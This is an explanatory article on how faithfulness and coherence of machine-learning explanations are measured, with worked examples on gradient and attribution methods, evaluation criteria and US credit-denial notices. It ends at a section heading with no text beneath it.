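# Faithfulness and coherence metrics for evaluating the explanations of machine learning models

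## Explanations, input gradients, and the two qualities being scored

Faithfulness and coherence metrics score explanations of machine learning models' outputs. When a model refuses a loan, labels a photograph or rates a film review, a second procedure (sometimes the model itself) produces an explanation of why. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour. Coherence is the degree to which it is consistent with itself, with explanations of similar cases, or with what people already know. An explanation can have one quality without the other, so researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations, try to measure them separately.

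### Three forms of explanation

A bank's model might score loan applicants on income, existing debt, and years in the current job, with income and debt measured in units of $10,000.

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × years

The bank lends when the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 5, a debt of 4 and 2 years in the job scores 10 − 12 + 1 = −1, so the bank refuses.

One way to explain the refusal is with an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered to this one output. Here that might be +10 for income, −12 for debt and +1 for years in the job. With images, the features are pixels, and software usually displays the numbers over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map. A rationale lists only the features offered as reasons, without numbers, such as "debt" in the bank's case or the words "dull" and "overlong" in a film review that a model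 rated as negative. A written explanation is ordinary prose, such as "We declined the application because your debt is high relative to your income."

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted the explanations in several hundred papers into 14 types, including decision trees and typical examples. Feature importance, their name for attributions, was the most common type.

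The forms of explanation differ in how much there is to check. An attribution gives a sign and a size for every feature, while a rationale only specifies which features are included. It is even less clear what to check in the sentence about debt relative to income, because it suggests a ratio and the bank's model only adds and subtracts. The meaning of an attribution's numbers also depends on the method that produced them.

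### The input gradient and the methods around it

The input gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes when one feature moves very slightly and the others stay put. For a model f and an input x with features x₁ to xₙ, the gradient for feature i is

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The bank's model is linear, so its gradients are 2, −3 and 0.5 for every applicant. Another $1,000 of debt (0.1 of a unit) lowers the score by 0.3. In a neural network, the gradients change from one input to the next. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived them for image classifiers as the weights of a linear approximation that holds only near a given image. They interpreted a large gradient as a sign that a very small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Computing all the gradients takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used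 in training but extended to the pixels.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate it by comparing a deep network's gradients to the coefficients of a linear model, which people debug by looking at coefficient times value. The product also doesn't depend on the scale of a feature's units. If the bank recorded income in dollars, the gradient for income would shrink from 2 to 0.0002, but the product would still be 10.

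Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, brings in a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent: a black image, say, or an average applicant. The method averages the gradients along the straight path from baseline to input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method uses a path because the gradient at the input alone can be zero for a feature that matters. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Suppose the baseline x′ is the average applicant, with an income of 6, a debt of 2, 4 years in the job and a score of 8. The refused applicant scores −1, so the attributions sum to −1 − 8 = −9.

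| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 5 | 6 | 2 | +10 | −2 |
| Debt | 4 | 2 | −3 | −12 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | | | | −1 | −9 |

The income scores of +10 in one column and −2 in the next are both correct. An income of $50,000 helps the applicant compared with having no income, but hurts compared with the average applicant's $60,000.

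SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced it after observing that gradients can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart, which makes the value at any single point less informative than a local average. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range generally worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

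LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. It makes many altered copies of the input by dropping words or greying out patches, and records the model's output on each (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

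*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. In its simplest version, the features switch one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. A feature's attribution is the average change in the score when that feature switches, taken over every possible order of switching. Since n features have n! orders, exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as n grows, and software has to approximate the average.

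For the bank's model, LIME and SHAP would both return −2, −6 and −1 if "absent" meant the average applicant's value. Such agreement depends on the features not interacting. Sundararajan and his co-authors give an example where they do interact, a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. Averaging over the orders in which the numbers can be switched from baseline to input credits each with one half, because the output rises only at the second switch. The researchers concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

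### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out a distinction that later reviews lean on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. (Other authors write "fidelity", "correctness" or "descriptive accuracy" for roughly the same thing.)

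A convincing explanation can misdescribe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns to write as a person would, but nothing in its training ties what it writes to the model's computation. If the bank replaced its formula with one that scored applicants by postcode alone, but kept an old generator of this kind for its letters, the letters would still cite debt and income and read just as well as before. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

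An explanation that is faithful but incoherent is often useful. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME put high weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Rejecting this explanation as incoherent would have meant keeping a bad classifier, because the explanation was probably faithful. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

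Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need one. Annotators' labels of the "right" words do not help either, because they show what a model ought to use, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. The argument is strong for large networks but weaker for a model like the bank's, whose formula anyone can read.

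They extend the rule to tests of whether explanations help users. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

The word "process" is hard to pin down because nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption but don't defend it. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because a lookup table and a formula can agree on every input. In practice, a metric with "faithfulness" in its name usually measures faithfulness to behaviour, meaning how the output responds to the input.

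They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simple enough to read leaves out part of what the model does, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and set of inputs, and answering that requires a number.

### Three senses of coherence

"Coherence" has at least three meanings in this literature. An explanation can be internally coherent, meaning that its parts fit together. A letter that cites the applicant's debt as a reason for the decision in one sentence and calls the debt unimportant in the next is incoherent in this sense. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the model.

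Coherence can also hold across similar cases. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $100 and whose scores barely differ should receive nearly the same attribution. Nauta and her co-authors list this as a separate property, "continuity". Jacovi and Goldberg place the same requirement among the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, because if a model makes similar decisions in similar cases, its reasoning was presumably similar, and so the explanations should be too. The two qualities therefore overlap. Still, a procedure that returned the same attribution for every applicant would score perfectly on similarity across cases while giving the bank no information about how the model makes its decisions.

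Coherence can also mean agreement with human knowledge, which amounts to plausibility. In their review, Nauta et al. use the word only in this sense, covering background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus, and explicitly distinguish it from internal coherence. Smilkov et al. come close to the same sense when they compare methods for "visual coherence", by which they mean, for instance, that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. Judging this takes a person who knows where the object is and believes that the model ought to look there, and that belief can be wrong. Sundararajan et al. show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf beneath it. They suggest that an object's surroundings may contribute to a prediction, in which case a metric that rewards highlights for staying inside a box around the butterfly would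 penalise a correct heatmap.

### Why explanations need scores at all

Measuring a classifier's accuracy is easy because the test set comes with answers, but most trained models have no ground-truth explanation to compare against. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that having one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an attribution has one unknown per feature and only a single prediction to constrain them. For example, completeness requires the refused applicant's three numbers to sum to −9, and infinitely many triples satisfy that.

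Methods fill the gap with different assumptions, so their answers differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A value of 1 means the features are ranked in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Someone who gets different rankings from two methods needs some way to choose between them.

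Looking at an explanation is not enough to tell whether it is correct. Dembinsky and his co-authors give the example of a heatmap for a picture that a model has labelled as a bird. If the heatmap doesn't highlight the bird, it may be correctly showing that the model relies on the wrong thing, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. A heatmap that does highlight the bird is not conclusive either, because a bad explanation of a bad model can also highlight it.

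Researchers have nonetheless long relied on judging explanations by eye. Nauta and her co-authors reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that seemed convincing, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with users.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a newer count in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) arguing that the field should settle its definitions and evaluation standards before inventing more methods. They searched the abstracts of three large conferences from 2023 and 2024 for keywords, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were really about explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that remained. Of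 these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% included user studies, and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. People checked only 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers and agreed with 88% of those they checked. The questions also concerned what papers claimed, so the 56% figure doesn't show how many of those evaluations were any good.

Moshkovitz and her co-authors also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, 12 had used quantitative metrics, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is too small to give precise percentages. Moshkovitz and her co-authors conclude that practitioners ignore the existing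 metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. That may be so, but the answers fit a simpler account equally well, in which practitioners have dozens of metrics to choose from and no clear idea what each one measures.

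## Deciding what the explanation claims before scoring it

Computing a faithfulness score requires a definite claim to check, but people can read a list of numbers or a set of highlighted words as several different claims. Evaluators therefore need to choose the claim before the metric.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a model with three features, a, b and c, raises the problem:

z = 4a + b − 2c

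output = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability. With a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, z is 1.4 and the output is 0.80.

| Feature | Value | Gradient of z | Gradient times input | Change in output if set to zero | Change in output if raised by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.07 | +0.06 |
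| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.45 | +0.02 |
| c | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

Feature a has the largest gradient, and a small change to a moves the output more than the same change to any other feature. Feature b has the largest gradient times input, and setting b to zero lowers the output far more than setting a to zero. Both attributions are exact. The gradient describes sensitivity, or how fast z changes as a feature changes slightly. Gradient times input describes contribution, or how much of z comes from the feature having its present value instead of zero.

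Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. Their model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. They call attributions that measure sensitivity "local" and those that measure contribution "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts this distinction and recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

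A correct attribution can look wrong when researchers ignore that advice. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, define faithfulness through small changes to the input. In their definition by sign, a positive attribution means that a small enough increase in the feature raises the output and a small enough decrease lowers it. Their definition by size requires the attributions s to predict the effect of a small change h:

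f(x + h) = f(x) + h · s + error, where error / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

They prove that for a differentiable model, only the gradient satisfies the definition by size. The proof is short because the condition is essentially the definition of a derivative. They also concede that "impact on the output" could be measured in other ways.

Potyka and colleagues then tested several methods on logistic regression, which, like the three-feature model, applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. On three datasets (banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes), LIME's attributions ranked the features almost exactly as the model's weights did, with average rank correlations of 0.98 or higher. SHAP's correlations were between −0.07 and 0.27, and the researchers concluded that its scores can be highly misleading on continuous data.

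The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. SHAP measures contribution relative to a baseline, while the weights measure sensitivity. In the three-feature model, ranking the features by the size of their exact contributions to z gives b, c, a, and ranking them by the size of their gradients gives a, c, b. The rank correlation is −1 (or 0.5 if the signs are kept), even though both rankings are correct. Sampling error may still explain some of SHAP's poor results, because the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of comparing contribution with sensitivity.

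### Three families of criteria

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight published criteria for attributions and rationales into three families, according to what each criterion takes the explanation to claim.

Correspondence criteria treat the numbers in an attribution as predictions of how the model's score will change. Infidelity measures the squared error of those predictions, and faithfulness correlation measures whether the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together.

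Under a dependence criterion, the claim is that the model relied on the features the explanation picks out, so changing them should change the model's output. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how much the output drops when the rationale is deleted. If the rationale is "b", deleting it means setting b to zero, which lowers the three-feature model's output from 0.80 to 0.35 and supports the claim.

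The third family, retained support and invariance, tests whether the chosen features are enough. Sufficiency keeps only the rationale and checks that the score stays high. Other criteria alter everything outside the explanation and check that the score hardly moves. Keeping b and setting a and c to zero raises the output from 0.80 to 0.88, because c was pulling it down.

Shanklin and colleagues write all eight criteria in a single form, the faithfulness functional:

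Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's score for the output that needs explaining. The other symbols stand for the three components of a criterion:

- **Comparisons (ν).** A rule generates changed inputs x′ to set beside x. Each ω is one such comparison.
- **Assessment (ℓ).** A formula turns the two scores, s(x) and s(x′), into a mark for the explanation.
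- **Aggregation (A).** An operation, usually a mean or a correlation, combines the marks into one number.

Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, between the input x and a copy x′ with the rationale deleted, and its assessment is the drop in the model's score, s(x) − s(x′). The area over the perturbation curve, a criterion for heatmaps, uses the same assessment but makes many comparisons. It removes the top-ranked region of the image, then the top two, and so on, and averages the drops. A version in this form counts as a rewriting of a published criterion only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original does and chooses its comparisons without using the model's scores. Tests that retrain the model on altered data do not fit this form.

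Changing only the comparisons can change which explanation scores better. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from an image of a handwritten digit, once in the order ranked by integrated gradients and once in the order ranked by occlusion, which sets each pixel to zero on its own and records the effect. Occlusion's order changed the model's score faster at first, but after about 20 removals the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that occlusion is better at describing each pixel in isolation, and integrated gradients at describing many pixels together. This was a single image, but it shows that the description of a pixel-removal test should include how many pixels are removed.

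### When two criteria rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. The three-feature model gives an example, where z is the score and the two explanations are the gradient (4, 1, −2) and gradient times input (0.4, 2, −1).

The gradient does better on a correspondence test that adds 0.1 to one feature at a time. The actual changes in z are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the gradient multiplied by 0.1 predicts all three exactly. Gradient times input multiplied by 0.1 predicts 0.04, 0.2 and −0.1, for a mean squared error of 0.05. Gradient times input does better on a dependence test that sets the top-ranked feature to zero. Its top feature is b, and removing b lowers z by 2, while removing the gradient's top feature, a, lowers z by 0.4.

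Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank two rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a model rates a film review that contains the words "dull", "awful" and "overlong". The model's score for "negative" is 0.6 if the review has at least one of "dull" and "awful", plus 0.3 if it has "overlong", so this review scores 0.9. "Dull" is the better rationale by sufficiency, because keeping only "dull" leaves a score of 0.6, while keeping only "overlong" leaves 0.3. But "overlong" is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score to 0.6, while deleting "dull" changes nothing as long as "awful" is still there.

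For their proof, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on-off features that outputs 20 when all four are on. They scored three attributions for the same output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
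| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best under each criterion. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models and explanation methods. Still, in such a case, a developer who picks the criterion after seeing the scores could present any of the three attributions as the most faithful.

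### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and a rationale or attribution alone doesn't specify one. A rationale might mean that the output depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution might be a set of predictions, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features. On this view, the eight criteria specify the claim in different ways, and the right way depends on what the explanation is for.

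They contrast this view with two others. The first is that the criteria may be noisy measures of a single quantity, in which case researchers would need better measures and a check that they converge. The second is that researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness and privacy. Some might say that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it picks out, while others might accept it if removing those features lowered the model's score.

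The noise account explains the examples above poorly, because every number in the three-feature model is exact and the two attributions still swap places. It does fit some disagreements, such as when two auditors both want the average applicant as their baseline but estimate that average from different samples. They then have two noisy estimates of the same quantity. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference can be a source of noise in some cases and not in others.

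Their case against rival concepts seems weaker where it relies on the functional. They point out that all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and changed inputs, and so share a standard of accuracy. But the functional only admits criteria that work this way, so it excludes from the start any concept of faithfulness that is about a network's internal process. The researchers do limit their conclusion to behavioural tests of attributions and rationales, and within that scope their reading is the most convincing of the three.

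Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. To complete it, they proposed that an explanation should accurately describe the causes of the model's decision, and that those causes should match the ones readers will infer from the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the rules an institution must follow and the purpose of giving the explanation.

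### Credit-denial notices in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit generally has to tell the applicant the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues. This is in effect a legal requirement of faithfulness, but the interpretation doesn't prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons.

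Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives for declining an applicant (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). The bank's model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve and calculates the difference between the two applicants' scores in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The lender then uses the simplest version of SHAP, with the approved applicant as the baseline, to divide this difference among the features. The features or groups of features with the largest contributions become the stated reasons.

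Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is the same as maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. They then ask which of the variant's built-in choices are justified in this setting, and find the strongest support for using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. This choice fits the notice's purpose, which is to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. It also fits one purpose of the law, which is to show people where they fell short so that they can improve their applications or correct errors.

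The worked example in Nair and colleagues uses a very different reference. It sets each feature at a favourable 75th-percentile value, which gives a default probability of 0.016. The approval cutoff is 0.25, and one refused applicant in their simulated data has a default probability of 0.294. In log-odds, that applicant is 3.24 from the reference but only 0.22 from the cutoff, so almost all of the difference that the procedure divides up is between a borderline applicant and an excellent one. Their method would work equally well with a closer reference, and they discuss several, including the nearest point on the decision boundary.

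The reason given in the letter can depend on the reference. For the refused loan applicant in the previous section (income 5, debt 4, 2 years in the job), the main reason was debt when the reference was the average applicant. Suppose that applicants who only just qualify have an average income of 6, a debt of 4 and 3 years in the job. Relative to these averages, income contributes −2, debt 0 and years in the job −0.5, so the main reason is income.

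The law does not entirely settle which reference to use, because the official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and Shanklin and colleagues cite it to support a reference near the threshold. The other uses the average over all applicants. The case for the closer reference therefore depends mostly on the purpose of the notice.

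Shanklin and colleagues' analysis gives even less support for the number of reasons, because they fix it in advance and compare only notices of the same length. They couldn't have used the mean contribution to choose the number, because adding a reason with a smaller contribution always lowers the mean, so the shortest notice would usually score highest.

How to treat features that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone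 would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss a penalty that two factors cause together. If the penalty applies whenever either factor is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves it in place, so neither factor is credited with it. Splitting joint effects between factors avoids counting them twice, and looking at individual corrections helps applicants find consequential errors. The regulation doesn't specify which of these aims takes priority.

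Lenders also have to decide what counts as one reason. Nair and colleagues combine closely related features, such as three measures of overdue accounts, and recompute the contributions for the groups. For one applicant, the three measures contribute a total of 4.55 when scored separately and 4.48 when scored as a group. The gap is small here, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's contribution doesn't generally equal the sum of its parts. Grouping can also hide what an applicant needs to know, since a large contribution from "revolving credit" could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Even if the contributions add up exactly to the difference in scores, the lender may have chosen an unsuitable reference or named the wrong field.

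### Choices to write down before scoring

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Four of the choices it covers determine what a faithfulness score means, and all four matter even for very small models. They also advise researchers to confirm that two methods explain the same output, with the same features and baseline, before reporting that the methods disagree.

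In the three-feature model, the output scored could be z or the probability. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers z by 0.4, lowers it by 2 and raises it by 1. The net drop is 1.4, exactly the difference between z at the input and z with all three features at zero. For the probability, the separate effects add up to about 0.4, but the total difference is only 0.3. An attribution could therefore match every single-feature effect on the probability and still fail a test of whether its numbers sum to the total change.

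If the evaluator uses b's typical value, 2, as the baseline that represents its absence, b contributes nothing. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attribution as the one correct answer. Otherwise, researchers who choose a different baseline are asking a different question.

Whether an attribution has the correct sign can depend on the size of the change in the feature. Potyka and colleagues describe an anomaly detector that outputs sigmoid(x²), so values far from zero in either direction look suspicious. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, while raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73. A negative attribution for x is therefore correct for the change to 0 but not for the change to 1.

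The ranking of features can depend on whether the sign of a change counts. In the three-feature model, setting a to zero lowers the probability by 0.07, and setting c to zero raises it by 0.11. As a one-feature rationale, a ranks above c if the criterion rewards drops in probability, but c ranks first if it rewards changes in either direction.

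## Scoring an explanation against the model's input gradients

The model's input gradient is the obvious reference for checking an explanation of how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Software can compute the gradient exactly for any differentiable model, and nobody has to decide what the model's reasons should be. The evaluator scores an attribution by how closely it matches the gradient.

Many practitioners lack a reference of this kind. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation methods, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate online study, the researchers showed participants conflicting attributions and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a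 favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### From one output to an average score

The evaluator first chooses which output to differentiate. It must be the output that the explanation describes. In a two-class classifier, any change that raises one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, so the gradients of the two probabilities have equal magnitudes and opposite signs. If the evaluator uses the wrong class's gradient, an explanation that exactly matches the right one will still appear to rank the features correctly by importance, but their signs will appear reversed.

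The public leaderboard for *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, may contain a mistake of this kind. For a model that predicts whether homeowners will repay a line of credit, plain gradients score 0.957 for ranking the top features correctly, but only 0.469 when the signs also have to match. Reversed signs for about half of the homeowners would produce this drop.

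A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, so there are thousands of outputs whose gradient could be taken. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses the gradient of the difference between the predicted word's score and the score of one alternative. This gradient shows how each input word affects how much higher the predicted word scores than the alternative.

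One backward pass then gives the gradient, but the ranking it gives the features depends on their units. In the three-feature model of the previous section (z = 4a + b − 2c, with a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 0.5), the gradient is (4, 1, −2), so a ranks first. If b's unit were ten times larger, its gradient would be 10 and b would rank first. Evaluators can avoid this dependence by putting all the features on a common scale before training the model, as Agarwal et al. do.

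A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient for one word is therefore also a list, which an evaluator has to reduce to a single number. Suppose a word's embedding is (2, 1) and its gradient is (0.3, −0.4). The gradient's length, 0.5, measures sensitivity but has no sign, so an evaluator who uses it as the reference can't score whether an explanation gets the signs right. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the word's gradient times input, whose sign can be scored.

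The last step is to compare the attribution with the gradient on each input and average the results over a test set. The results can vary a lot between inputs, which the average doesn't show. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on a neural network for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Evaluators should therefore report the spread of the scores as well as the mean.

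### Agreement scores

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. For an attribution e and a gradient g, it is

cos(e, g) = Σᵢ eᵢgᵢ / (‖e‖ ‖g‖)

where ‖e‖ is the length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the attribution is a positive multiple of the gradient and −1 when it is a negative multiple.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the features. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's positions in the two rankings, and there are n features and no ties, then

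ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Krishna and colleagues based their scores on what the data scientists they interviewed looked at. Twenty-four of the 25 thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They typically examined the top 5 to 10 features instead, and most paid attention to which features appeared, their order and their signs.

Feature agreement is the share of the k most important features that two attributions have in common:

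FA(e, g, k) = |top(e, k) ∩ top(g, k)| / k

Here top(e, k) is the set of k features with the largest absolute values in e. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both attributions, and signed rank agreement requires both. Each count is divided by k. Pairwise rank agreement has no cut-off and is the share of all feature pairs that the two attributions rank in the same order of importance.

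A rationale has no ranks or signs, so feature agreement is the only one of these scores that applies to it directly, with k set to the number of features in the rationale.

The three-feature model shows how far apart the scores can be. The two attributions to compare are the gradient, (4, 1, −2), and gradient times input, (0.4, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 5.6 / (4.58 × 2.27) = 0.54. Their Spearman correlation, as the previous section found, is 0.5 for signed values and −1 for absolute values, where the rankings are a, c, b and b, c, a. Pairwise rank agreement is 0.67 with signs and 0 without. The top-k scores depend on k:

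| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Depending on the agreement score used, an evaluator could report anything from complete disagreement to complete agreement between the same two attributions. The evaluator should therefore choose the score before seeing the results. A developer deciding which feature to investigate first needs top-1 agreement, while a lender who needs to know whether debt counted for or against an applicant needs a score that includes signs.

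Scores also need to be compared with those of random rankings. Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of features, and it stays high when k is close to that. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement. The researchers report that methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other metrics, and at least part of that difference is due to chance.

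*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) also compares attributions by Euclidean distance, which depends on their magnitude. In the three-feature model, the gradient is 3.9 away from gradient times input and 4.6 away from the doubled gradient, (8, 2, −4). Gradient times input is therefore the closer match by this metric, although the doubled gradient gets a perfect score on every other one.

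Even a high score on a well-chosen measure may not be due to the explanation method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models with agreement between explanations as part of the objective, so two explanation methods can agree because of how developers trained the model.

Using the gradient as the reference favours some methods from the start. On the tabular datasets, Krishna and colleagues found that gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently showed strong disagreement. They call this a dichotomy among gradient-based methods. It matches the distinction between sensitivity, which gradients and SmoothGrad measure, and contribution, which gradient times input and integrated gradients measure. The split was less clear on text. On images, the rank correlation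 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels.

### Infidelity and the size of the change

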